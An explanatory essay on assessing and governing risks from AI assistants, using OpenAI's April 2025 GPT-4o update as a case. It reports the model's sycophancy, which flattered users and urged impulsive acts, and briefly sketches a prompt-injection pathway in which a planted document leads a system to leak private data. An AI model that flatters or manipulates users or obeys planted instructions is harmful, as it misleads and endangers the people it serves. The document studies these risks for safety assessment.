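An assessor can estimate failure rates and injuries only for hazards somebody has decided to measure. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update had a flaw that none of the company's release tests measured, although people there had been discussing the risk for some time.

### The GPT-4o update

The flaw was sycophancy, or excessive agreement with users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from earlier the same week, reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

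OpenAI trains its models partly by having them write replies, scoring the replies with several reward signals, and making high-scoring replies more likely. The update combined several changes, including some that made more use of users' feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Ratings can favour agreeable replies. Memory also made the problem worse in some cases, although OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general. The developer of the invented assistant plans very similar changes.

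OpenAI had checked the update in four ways:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus replies on subjects such as suicide and health | No measure of sycophancy |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
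| Expert testers | Long conversations with the model | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |

An A/B test compares users who get the new version with users who still have the old one. Like the invented release board, OpenAI judged the new version partly by the kind of rating it had trained the model to earn, so this test was unlikely to reveal sycophancy.

The expert testers came closest to finding the problem, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The company gave more weight to good numbers than to the testers' vague unease, and now calls that the wrong decision.

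The software developer Simon Willison thinks the biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers (Willison (2025), *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post with the same title as OpenAI's). This criticism is fair in hindsight, but OpenAI doesn't report how often testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be harmless. If such false alarms are common, acting on every doubt would block many good releases. With a specific test for sycophancy, the company wouldn't have had to decide how much weight to give the testers' doubts.

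OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April and by Sunday had noticed a problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block future releases over problems with behaviour, even if the only evidence was qualitative. This account comes from OpenAI, which did not publish the test scores or an estimate of how many people the update had harmed.

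### Four kinds of omission

People at OpenAI already knew that sycophancy was a hazard, but the company had not tested for it, so another brainstorming session wouldn't have helped. To prevent this kind of omission, an assessor can check that each hazard in the register has a test and that a bad result can stop the release.

Sometimes a team misses a hazard that is already known elsewhere. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, studied two teams of hospital staff who used FMEA to examine how their hospitals gave two antibiotics. Neither team listed missed doses, although these were the most common failure with the two drugs in three years of reports from the same hospitals. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of types that the teams had listed, and 7 of the other 9 were missed doses. The teams could have found this hazard by reading their hospitals'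 incident reports.

Other hazards could be foreseen from facts that are already available, but nobody has put those facts together, as with the rental cars that stopped the ferries. A structured analysis such as STPA can help find these hazards, and so can a second team.

The remaining hazards are not foreseeable, because they depend on something that nobody could have known at the time. Nobody can give an example from the assistant's future, since describing the hazard would mean foreseeing it. Past examples are debatable. OpenAI says that it saw less use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice a year earlier, and that this use was not a primary focus. But people were already confiding in ELIZA, a simple chatbot, in the 1960s, so rapid growth alone does not make this use unforeseeable.

 

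Developers have an interest in calling a missed hazard unforeseeable, because that excuses them for missing it. A fairer standard is whether a competent outsider could have described the hazard with the information available at the time.

### Two teams and the hazards that neither found

Biologists can estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and counting how many fish in the next catch have marks. This method, called capture–recapture, also works with two teams that look for hazards separately. Suppose one team finds 40 hazards in the new version of the assistant, another finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The second team has found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If it has also found 30% of all the hazards, then its own 30 hazards are 30% of about 100:

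total ≈ (found by team 1 × found by team 2) / found by both = (40 × 30) / 12 = 100

Together the teams have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different hazards, so about 42 are missing. Even if all the method's assumptions hold, chance alone leaves the total uncertain, with a range of roughly 75 to 145.

The formula assumes that the teams work independently on the same system, that every hazard is equally easy to find, and that somebody can tell when two entries describe the same hazard. In practice, some hazards are much easier to find than others. Both teams find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

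The error can be very large. Suppose there are 500 hazards, of which 20 are obvious and 480 are obscure. The first team finds 80% of the obvious ones and 5% of the obscure ones, for a total of 16 + 24 = 40. The second finds 70% and 3.3%, for a total of 14 + 16 = 30. On average, the teams will have 12 in common, almost all of them obvious. These counts are the same as before, so the formula again gives 100 instead of 500.

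Teams that use the same checklist will also overlap too much, which makes the estimate too low. Two language models probably will too, because they tend to share mistakes. The estimate will be too high if one team concentrates on memory and the other on training, because dividing the work leaves them with few hazards in common. Errors in matching hazards also change the estimate. If the assessor recognises only 9 of the 12 shared hazards, it rises to 133. If the assessor recognises all 12 but wrongly pairs three more, it falls to 80.

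Caseley, Guerra and Froome tried the method on a real project in *Measuring Hazard Identification* (2006). Two contractors were competing to supply the same equipment to Britain's Ministry of Defence, and each made its own list of hazards. Halfway through the assessment, the lists had 46 and 40 hazards, with 22 in common, which implies a total of about 84. At the end, the lists had 40 and 41, with 35 in common, which implies a total of about 47. The contractors had found 46 between them.

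On these figures, the combined lists went from about three-quarters complete to almost fully complete. But the project had dropped some optional features in the meantime, and without them the halfway estimate was about 68. A different auditor matched the lists the second time, and matching takes judgement. For example, one contractor listed stress, poor training and poor manuals separately, while the other just wrote "human error". Both contractors used HAZOP, checklists and their experience of similar projects, so they may well have overlooked the same things.

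The contractors also disagreed about how severe the hazards were. They gave the same severity rating to 23 of the 35 hazards they had both found. For two hazards, one contractor chose "negligible" and the other chose "catastrophic". Some of these differences had good explanations, such as one design containing more toxic material than the other.

People use the same method in software inspections to estimate how many bugs remain, and *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* warns of extreme over- and underestimates there.

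That paper proposes a procedure for choosing between capture–recapture and another method, and reports that the procedure avoided such extremes on real inspection data. For hazards, the most likely error is an estimate that is too low. A large overlap is therefore only weak evidence that the list is complete, though a small one is a good reason to keep looking.

### New types of incident

A developer with a collection of incident reports can use a different method, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. Suppose the developer of the assistant has sorted 400 reports by type, and 24 types appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next report will be of a new type is:

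24 / 400 = 6%

Of the 400 reports, 24 are of a type that appears in none of the other 399. Each of those 24 would have introduced a new type if it had arrived last, so the next report should have about a 6% chance of being of a new type.

The method assumes that the reports are independent random draws from the same source as future reports. If so, the estimate is very slightly too high on average, because it compares each report with 399 others, while the next report will be compared with 400. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) notes that this bias shrinks as the number of reports grows. The paper also calculates the worst-case error, which is about 4 percentage points for 400 reports.

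Real reports are not independent. If a newspaper covers a strange case, 20 people may report the same thing, and a type that would have appeared once now appears 20 times, which makes the estimate too low. The estimate leaves out harms that nobody reports, such as postponed visits to the doctor, and reports about the old version may be a poor guide to the new one. The result also depends on how finely the developer sorts the reports. If every report has its own type, the estimate is 100%, and if they all go under "bad advice", it is zero.

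The 6% is a share of future reports. To estimate the number of missing types, statisticians use a lower bound that Anne Chao published in 1984. It is the square of the number of types that appear once, divided by twice the number that appear twice. If nine types appear exactly twice, at least 24² / (2 × 9) = 32 types are probably still missing.

*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies Good–Turing reasoning to the conditions in which people use a machine-learning system, a connection researchers have seldom made explicit. It counts conditions for which the developer has too little data, as well as those with none. For the assistant, the developer could estimate the share of conversations that fall in combinations of language and subject for which it has tested fewer than 30 replies.

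Neither capture–recapture nor Good–Turing shows how severe the missing hazards are. Capture–recapture counts a slightly rude reply and a fatal overdose as one hazard each. Good–Turing gives more weight to common incidents, so a failure that would kill 1,000 people once in 20 years makes almost no difference to the 6%. The assessor could repeat the calculation for severe hazards only, but the numbers would be small. If one team had found six severe hazards and the other five, with three in common, the estimate of ten in total would depend on only three matches.

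These methods also don't reveal hazards that are on the list but have no test. They would not have helped OpenAI with sycophancy.

### How much different teams and methods overlap

Studies in older industries have produced very different results. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared two methods at a London service for patients who take warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Five staff members spent six hours on a version of FMEA, and five others with the same mix of jobs spent two hours on structured brainstorming with "what if" questions. The first group found 72 risks and the second found 61, and each missed more than half of the risks the other found. If 30 risks were on both lists, the capture–recapture estimate of the total would be about 150.

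The lists also had little overlap with the risks raised in earlier incident investigations, staff interviews and board meetings. The participants had never used these methods, and the researchers often disagreed at first about which risks matched, so some of the difference may be a matter of wording. But the same two people led both sessions, which probably made the lists more alike.

Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy with a commercial interest in the subject, reports much better results. At several industrial sites, it had two equally expert teams carry out a HAZOP on the same unit. Their findings overlapped by 80%, and each team missed 5% of the major accident scenarios that the other had found. If the teams' misses were independent, only about 1 in 400 major scenarios would be missed by both, but independence is unlikely when experts have similar training and use the same method.

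Comparing the list with accidents is a stricter test, because it can reveal hazards that every team missed. Caseley and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Suokas, in which HAZOP found 71% of the hazards that appeared in accident reports. In one of his cases, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards. *Comparing PHA Review Techniques* also concludes from industrial accidents that reviews miss hazards, and criticizes the "check the box" mentality that persists anyway.

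Part of the explanation may be that a chemical plant has drawings that show every pipe, while a clinic depends on what patients and staff do. The assistant is more like the clinic, so its developer should expect different teams to find different hazards. Potts and colleagues recommend using several methods and combining their results with other sources, such as incident reports. That seems a better use of money than having one team repeat the same method more thoroughly.

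### Unknown scenarios in automated driving

Carmakers also have to deal with dangers that nobody has listed. ISO (2022), the International Organization for Standardization, covers this in ISO 21448, a standard for driver assistance and automated driving. The standard concerns danger that arises even though nothing has broken, such as when a car brakes hard because its software has mistaken a road sign for a vehicle. It sorts scenarios into four areas:

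| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: no change needed | Area 2: evaluate the risk and change the design if necessary |
| Unknown | Area 4: harmless, but nobody has identified it | Area 3: look for these scenarios and show that the remaining risk is low enough |

Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, explain that manufacturers must evaluate the known hazardous scenarios explicitly and use statistical testing for the unknown ones. The size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. A thousand unknown scenarios that almost never occur may matter less than a single one that occurs every winter. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) counts 16 methods that the standard suggests for evaluating the remaining risk, such as driving a test fleet for a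 long time or randomly varying the details of known scenarios.

An example in the standard shows how to measure the risk of scenarios that nobody has identified. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) works through this example, which is about an automatic emergency brake. The dangerous behaviour is braking for no reason, because another car might then hit the vehicle from behind. The example requires this to happen no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. To find that rate, the manufacturer divides the distance that all vehicles drive in a year by the number of such collisions.

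Suppose the result is one collision every 2 million kilometres. By the rule of three, a test fleet would have to drive about 6 million kilometres without any unnecessary braking to show, with 95% confidence, that the brake meets the limit. The test counts every case of unnecessary braking, whatever the cause, so the manufacturer doesn't need a list of everything that might trigger it.

Such tests become impractical when the acceptable rate is very low. If the limit is one fatal crash per 300 million kilometres, the fleet would have to drive 900 million kilometres without a fatal crash. Betschinske and colleagues looked for ways to reduce the driving required, but found that all had substantial shortcomings and none could fully replace road tests.

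The assistant's developer could also measure an outcome without listing its causes. Pharmacists could check a random sample of replies about children's medicines for any dangerous dose, whether it came from memory, a mistranslation or something nobody had considered. The search for new misbehaviour in deployment simulation goes further, because it doesn't start with a fixed list of outcomes.

The comparison with cars has limits, though. A car can endanger people in only a few basic ways, such as braking, accelerating or steering at the wrong moment. An assistant's replies can harm people in many more ways, so the developer still has to decide which outcomes to count, and could leave one out, as OpenAI did. The developer also has to start counting again with each new version of the assistant.

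Besides relying on tests, ISO 21448 requires manufacturers, before they release a car, to set up a process for monitoring it on the road. They may have to reconsider the risk if they discover a new hazard or an assumption changes, such as a traffic rule.

### Anticipation or resilience?

Safety researchers have long disagreed about how much improving the analysis can help. In *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, a study of a chemical plant, Taylor (1981) called completeness a necessity in any risk analysis and wrote that analysts should know which types of hazard they have found and which they have not yet investigated. By this reasoning, a missed hazard is a sign that the method needs improvement. The high overlap between HAZOP teams supports this view, as do claims that STPA finds everything older methods find and more. The GPT-4o case also supports it, because OpenAI could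 have tested for sycophancy before the release.

The sociologist Charles Perrow was much more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that in some complex systems, small failures combine in ways that nobody can predict. If the parts are also tightly coupled, one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene. Accidents are then a normal result of how the system works, and adding safety devices can make it more complex. Perrow wanted society to abandon nuclear power, for example, rather than rely on better monitoring, because its accidents could be catastrophic.

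The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky put more trust in learning from experience. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he contrasted anticipation, or preventing predicted dangers, with resilience, or coping with dangers once they appear. Money spent on preventing a harm that would never have happened is not available for dealing with one that does happen. People also learn what is dangerous partly by trying things, so banning anything that might go wrong can leave them less safe. Wildavsky accepted anticipation for well-understood dangers but preferred resilience for the rest. For the assistant, this would mean releasing a version to a few people first, monitoring it closely and being ready to withdraw it.

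The GPT-4o case also gives Wildavsky some support, since OpenAI noticed the problem within days and restored the old version about a day later. But flattery is easy to see in a single conversation. If the update had instead made people slightly less likely to see a doctor, and the developer had taken six months to notice, about 250,000 people would already have put off a visit, at the rate assumed earlier.

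Resilience also depends on being able to recover. OpenAI could restore the old model, but it couldn't undo what people had done on the new one's advice. A developer can't bring back a child who died of an overdose, or retrieve private information once the assistant has revealed it to strangers. It can learn from such harms and protect other people, but if 500 million people get the new version at once, a great many may already have been hurt.

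Anticipation can't prevent an irreversible harm that nobody foresees, but the developer can often limit the damage without knowing the cause. For example, it can require the assistant to ask for a child's weight, or to refer certain questions to a pharmacist, without knowing why the assistant might give a dangerous dose. Monitoring may be enough for harms that appear quickly and are easy to undo, such as an irritating tone. For harms that are permanent or take a long time to appear, the developer needs to set limits before release, even though its list of causes is incomplete.

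The developer can also bring in more teams to test how much more analysis would help. If a third team finds 20 new hazards and a fourth finds only three, the list may be close to the limit of what such teams can find, though they might all have missed the same hazards. If the fourth team instead finds 18 new ones, the list is clearly far from complete, and the developer should rely less on it when deciding how many people get the new version at once.

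## Deciding whether the risk is acceptable and having the decision checked

The release board must decide whether to release the new version of the assistant, release it to fewer people, or hold it back. Its risk register may have several hundred rows, each with its own range, so somebody has to combine them before the board can decide.

Estimates for different scenarios can be added if the scenarios cause the same kind of harm and no victim is counted twice. The four illnesses a week from the painkiller mix-up come to about 200 a year. If mistranslated doses cause another 60, the total is 260. Ranges are harder to add. Suppose ten scenarios each cause 100 illnesses a year, give or take 30. If the errors in the ten estimates are independent, they partly cancel out, and the total is 1,000, give or take about 95. If all ten estimates rely on the same guess about how many users will turn memory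 on, the estimates are all too high or all too low, and the total could be off by 300. Analysts therefore often have a computer repeat the sum thousands of times, each time with new values for the shared assumptions.

Many organisations use a risk matrix to compare different kinds of harm, such as overdoses, lost jobs and leaked secrets. A total number of illnesses doesn't help the board compare them.

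### Risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. Each box has a rating, and the rating determines who has to approve the risk. The developer might copy this one from an ordinary company's safety manual:

| Chance per user per year | Inconvenience | Illness or injury | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: more than 1 in 100 | Medium | High | High |
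| Occasional: 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 | Low | Medium | High |
| Rare: less than 1 in 100,000 | Low | Low | Medium |

Suppose a fault kills one user in a million each year. In the matrix, this is a "rare" event with a medium rating, but among 500 million users it means 500 deaths a year. Another fault, rated low, makes one user in 200,000 ill each year, which is 2,500 people. For a clinic with 2,000 patients, "rare" would mean less than one case in 50 years, so the word is misleading only when the number of users is very large.

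The developer can correct this by replacing the chance per user with the expected number of victims among all users, but other faults remain. In a mathematical analysis published in 2008, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. One reason is that very different risks share a box. In the matrix above, the box for rare deaths covers risks from nearly zero to 5,000 deaths a year.

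A matrix can also put risks in the wrong order. Suppose a simpler one has four boxes, divided at a probability of 50% and damage of 50 million euros. A risk below both lines is low, and a risk above just one is medium. Fault A has a 60% chance of costing 15 million euros, so it is medium, with an expected loss of 9 million. Fault B has a 40% chance of costing 35 million, so it is low, but its expected loss is 14 million. The same reversal affects every low and medium risk whose probability in percent and damage in millions of euros add up to 75, because the medium ones all have expected losses below 12.5 million and the low ones all have expected losses above that. The matrix ranks every such pair wrongly, so it is less accurate here than a coin toss, which would be right half the time.

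In that example, the more likely faults do less damage. The blog Eight to Late (2009) observes that many situations combine frequent small problems with rare large ones. One would expect the same of an assistant, which may annoy people every minute but very rarely cause a death. Cox, quoted by Wolters Kluwer, accepts that matrices can be very useful if likelihood and severity rise together.

The ratings in a risk matrix can't be added up. A matrix doesn't show whether 50 low risks amount to a medium one, yet assessors expect many small harms when a whole population uses a system. A board can still use a matrix to decide which risks to discuss first, as long as each rating has the estimated number of victims beside it.

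### Individual and societal risk

Safety regulators distinguish individual risk from societal risk. Individual risk is the chance that a particular person is harmed in a year. Societal risk concerns how many people are harmed, and how many at once.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates industrial safety, treats a one-in-a-million chance of death per year as broadly acceptable, and 1 in 10,000 as the most that the public should have to tolerate. If 10,000 people live near a chemical plant and each has a one-in-a-million risk, the plant would kill one of them every 100 years on average. An AI system that exposed each of its 500 million users to the same risk would kill an average of 500 of them a year.

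It isn't obvious that the larger number should make the assistant less acceptable. Its users are no worse off than the plant's neighbours. If 100 smaller companies each served 5 million people with an equally faulty assistant, there would still be 500 deaths. The benefits also grow with the number of users.

But there are good reasons to hold a larger service to a stricter standard. Suppose a 10-million-euro fix would prevent half of the deaths. With 5 million users, it would save two or three lives a year, at about 4 million euros per life in the first year. With 500 million users, it would save 250 a year, at 40,000 euros per life. British safety law requires employers to reduce risks until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Under that rule, a developer with more users must fix more faults, even if each user's risk is already tiny. A single error in a shared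 model can also hurt many people before anyone notices.

To see how often many people come to harm at once, analysts draw an F–N curve. For every number of victims *N*, it shows the frequency *F* of events that harm at least that many people. Here are four invented scenarios for the assistant:

| Scenario | Events per year | People seriously harmed per event | Events per year with at least that many victims |
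|---|---|---|---|
| A painkiller mix-up in one family | 200 | 1 | 200.111 |
| A bad update that lasts a day | 0.1 | 30 | 0.111 |
| An error shared with many clinics | 0.01 | 2,000 | 0.011 |
| Harmful advice that nobody detects for a year | 0.001 | 100,000 | 0.001 |

The last column adds up the frequencies from the bottom row upwards, and plotting it against the number of victims gives the curve. Both axes are usually logarithmic, because otherwise the 200 mix-ups would make the rarer events too small to read on the graph. The expected total is 200 + 3 + 20 + 100 = 323 victims a year. Nearly a third of that comes from an event that happens once in 1,000 years, so in most years the developer's records would show about 200 victims and make the risk look much smaller than it is.

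A regulator can draw a limit on the same graph. The British guideline for a single industrial site is that an accident killing 50 or more people should happen no more than once in 5,000 years. The Dutch guideline allows an accident with ten deaths once in 100,000 years and one with 100 deaths once in 10 million years, so an accident with ten times as many deaths must be 100 times as rare. This treats 100 deaths in one accident as worse than 100 separate deaths, which is a value judgement, not a statistical result.

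No established limit of this kind exists for AI assistants, and the industrial limits fit badly because they concern deaths near one site. F–N curves also apply only to separate events. Half a million postponed doctor's visits, spread evenly over a year, have no natural place on the graph, so the board needs a separate estimate of them.

### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Engineers in nuclear power and spaceflight use probabilistic risk assessment to combine many scenarios. They trace the sequences of events that could lead to an accident and estimate the probability of each step. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) offers a version for general-purpose AI, with a spreadsheet that guides assessors through it. This version is deliberately broad rather than deep, on the grounds that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is better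 than an excellent answer to the wrong one.

The assessor starts with the system's aspects, which fall into four groups. Capabilities are what the system can do, such as planning. Domain knowledge covers subjects such as biology or human psychology. Affordances are the inputs, settings and surroundings that let the system act, such as internet access. Impact domains are the areas where harm can occur, from people's bodies to ecosystems. Each group divides into smaller groups and then into individual hazards. The assessor also has to add hazards specific to the system.

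For each aspect, the assessor asks what would become possible if it reached the highest level plausible for this system while everything else stayed the same. For the invented assistant's memory, that could mean never forgetting a detail. The assessor then looks for harm from incompetence, such as an assistant with poor memory confusing a father with his daughter, and harm from competence, such as one with excellent memory learning which remarks keep a lonely user talking. Ordinary tests mostly look for harm from incompetence. More thorough assessments also examine pairs of aspects, since memory might be harmless until the assistant can also send emails.

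Assessors next describe a risk pathway, the chain from an aspect to a harm. In one of the paper's examples, a system can add outside documents to its store of knowledge. An attacker plants a document with hidden instructions, and the system stores it. When a later question retrieves the document, the system follows the instructions and sends private data to a stranger. Assessors can work forwards from an aspect or backwards from a harm. They also have a list of ways harm spreads or grows, such as small harms adding up or several organisations making the same error.

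Assessors then estimate each pathway's likelihood within a fixed period by multiplying conditional probabilities. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that the assistant's developer releases an update with a dangerous dose error this year, a 1 in 4 chance that nobody notices such an error for three days, and a 1 in 2 chance that a child is seriously hurt if it goes unnoticed that long. The pathway's likelihood for the year is then 1 in 80. Test results can help estimate the probability of individual steps. If testers got past a safety filter 30% of the time, that is partial evidence of how often attackers will, and the assessor has to judge how closely the test resembled real use.

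Assessors choose from nine bands of likelihood, from more than 1 in 10 to less than 1 in a trillion, because precise figures would often be guesses. They also choose from six bands of severity, from marginal harm to global catastrophe. For every pathway, they record their evidence, assumptions and doubts, and how much the estimate would change if a key assumption were wrong. Team members first make estimates separately. If the estimates differ widely, the members compare their reasons and revise their estimates. The team then uses the highest remaining estimate to avoid understating the risk.

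The spreadsheet converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9. The report card shows the highest level for each group of aspects and the highest level overall. It also sorts the risks under six headings, including public health and the failure of critical infrastructure. A second table counts the scenarios at each combination of likelihood and severity, and a log records the reasoning behind them.

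This method avoids the main fault of the matrix above because it estimates how likely a scenario is across society, rather than for one user. But its conversion table is still a risk matrix, so very different risks can get the same level. The headline result is the highest level found, which hides how risks add up. A system with 200 scenarios at level 5 gets the same result as a system with one. A board that uses the method for a very popular assistant should therefore read the table of counts as well as the report card.

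Wisakanto and colleagues don't test their estimates against outcomes. They describe the spreadsheet as an early version in initial user testing, and the evidence they report is favourable comments from experts who reviewed the method. They acknowledge that rare or unprecedented events are very hard to use for validation, and they leave for future work "hindcasting", which means applying the method to past cases to see whether it would have predicted them.

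Some of the estimates could be tested fairly soon. If assessors give each of 100 independent scenarios a probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, about one to ten of them should occur within the period. If 30 occurred, the assessors would have been far too optimistic. Nobody can check a one-in-a-billion estimate this way. Even nuclear power has taken decades to accumulate a record. An American study in 1975 estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. By 2011, the world's reactors had run for a combined 14,500 years or so, and at least five cores had melted. Many of those reactors differed from the two designs in the study, so the comparison is rough, but it is a good reason to treat untested estimates for AI cautiously.

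### Acceptance criteria and safety margins

An estimate doesn't determine how much risk is too much. The EU's Code of Practice leaves providers to set their own risk tiers. Its text, reproduced in *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires them to explain why using these tiers ensures that each risk and the overall risk are acceptable.

They must also leave a safety margin for three kinds of uncertainty. The risk may change, for instance if the model becomes more capable after the assessment. The assessment may be wrong, since testers may not have brought out everything the model can do and similar assessments may have been inaccurate. Safeguards may also fail, or attackers may get round them. The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but doesn't specify its size.

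The error in a developer's past forecasts is a good basis for choosing a safety margin. Suppose the invented developer sets a limit of 100 replies a week that give a dangerous dose, and its simulation forecasts 40. If the true rate in previous releases was up to three times the forecast, the board should plan for 120 and hold the version back. A margin of three would not have covered OpenAI's largest error in the simulation described earlier, which was a factor of 21.

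Providers must send the EU's AI Office a report with a detailed justification for going ahead. The report must describe how they made the decision and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. It must also include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant test, which makes it harder to show only flattering examples.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a developer's criteria might look like. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, wrote it for a hypothetical company. A model reaches one of the cyberattack tiers if it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before releasing such a model, the company would have to check the identity of anyone who wants to use its advanced hacking abilities. For harmful manipulation, the specified risk closest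 to a slight influence on millions of people, METR lists safeguards but leaves the tier blank for the developer to define.

METR also notes that the Code requires some way of judging overall risk but doesn't prescribe one. As an example of a numerical limit, METR cites another proposal's limit of no more than a 10% chance a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Such a limit is easy to understand, but the developer still has to justify the 10% and find a credible way to estimate the probability.

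Existing frameworks have mostly used capability thresholds. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compared eight companies with the Code and listed frameworks for five of them: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. METR describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each decided that a model might have reached the company's threshold for help with biological weapons, and added safeguards as a precaution. This is sensible when a single misuse could kill thousands of people. Wisakanto and colleagues criticise such frameworks for sorting complicated risks into a few coarse categories, leaving room for loose interpretation and typically relying on the company's own tests.

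Companies can also change their criteria. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic's new framework no longer contained the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A company may have good reasons for a change, but a reviewer should compare the old and new versions, particularly if a model was close to the old limit.

For gradual harms, the invented developer could set a limit on the number of people affected. For example, it could require the upper end of its estimate to be below 50,000 extra postponed doctor's visits a year. The developer should choose the limit before it sees the trial's results, and publish it.

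### Do the numbers hide a political choice?

Kaminski, in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, a 2023 law review article, objects that risk regulation can present policy decisions as technical ones. It typically assumes that people will use a technology and tries to fix its faults, when sometimes it might be better not to use the technology. It works best for harms that are easy to count and, in her view, tends to overlook other harms and people who are already marginalised. It also usually gives injured people no compensation.

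In the earlier example of users in distress, reporting only the net increase of 2,000 emergency cases assumes that keeping 18,000 people out of emergency care makes up for the 20,000 in crisis who ended up there. Someone who was in crisis might strongly disagree. The developer also earns money from all 20 million of these users, while the extra patients and their families bear the harm.

The board makes the same trade if it has no numbers. If it approves the version because "the benefits outweigh the risks", the same 20,000 people still go to hospital, but nobody outside the board can see that it accepted this, and perhaps its own members can't either. Wisakanto and colleagues similarly argue that written estimates and assumptions give people something specific to criticise. If an estimate omits a group, readers can at least compare it with a list of the people affected.

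Both arguments are partly right, because whether numbers hide a choice or expose it depends mostly on what the developer publishes and who can challenge it. A single total hides the choice, while separate figures for each group, with a list of harms that nobody could estimate, make it much easier to see. But publishing those details doesn't settle who should have the final say. Kaminski describes several models of risk regulation, including one that treats it as a form of democratic oversight and another that treats it as a company's management of its own risks. The Code seems closer to the second, since the provider sets the limits, although it has to report its reasons to a public authority.

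### Who checks the assessment?

The Digital Services Act requires designated services, which will include ChatGPT, to have an outside audit at least once a year. The provider chooses and pays the auditor, but the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can't have sold the provider other services related to the audited matters in the previous year. The audit covers the provider's legal duties, including risk assessment, and ends in an opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative. Unless the opinion is fully positive, the provider has a month to explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or why it won't.

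The provider must publish the audit and its risk assessment within three months of receiving the audit report, though it may remove confidential material. The first large platforms had to assess their risks in 2023, but the public could not read the results until late 2024. On a similar timetable, ChatGPT's first assessment might not appear until 2028, by which time OpenAI will probably have replaced the models it covers.

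The published reports vary in quality. In 2025 the DSA Civil Society Coordination Group, a coalition of campaign organisations, reviewed the first ones and criticised them for focusing too much on what users post and too little on how the services are designed, and for including too little data to show whether safeguards worked. Campaigners aren't neutral, but anyone can check the second criticism by looking for the data. X left Grok out of three successive reports, which is a more basic weakness because readers can't judge risk estimates that the reports don't include.

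Under the AI Act, the AI Office can demand documents directly. It issued its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, according to a legal commentary published by Mondaq. One set concerned safety and security, including independent evaluations and monitoring of models after release. The Commission hasn't named the recipients, though one of its vice-presidents reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

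Such a request is an early step in an investigation and doesn't mean a company has broken the law. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, require corrections and, in serious cases, restrict the model in the EU. A company that ignores a request or gives misleading answers faces a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. Businesses that build on a model can also complain to the AI Office. For example, the clinic's software supplier could complain if the assistant's developer withheld information about a known dose error.

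Outside researchers can test what the documents claim. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed experts on whether independent audits before release would reduce various types of risk. Between 62% and 87% agreed, depending on the risk, and 98% thought such audits were technically feasible. These figures are expert opinion, not measurements of how many harms audits prevent.

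The Code generally requires providers to give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable models after release, including versions with the fewest safeguards. Providers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. However, evaluators who can question the assistant but can't see users' conversations may find a dangerous reply without being able to estimate how many people receive it.

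Who counts as independent also matters. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a July 2026 workshop where the AI Office proposed scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Evaluators would need expertise in the risk they test and should be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. Experts from 19 organisations attended, and some raised questions and concerns about the proposal. The report, published in October 2026, gives the AI Office's current view, which may change. Independence will be hard to achieve if only a few organisations can do this work and most of their income comes from the same few developers.

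Somebody inside the company must also be responsible for acting on what outsiders find. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2026) lists four responsibilities that providers must assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. For the painkiller mix-up, the head of the memory team owns the risk. Somebody else should check whether her safeguards work, since she also wants her feature released.

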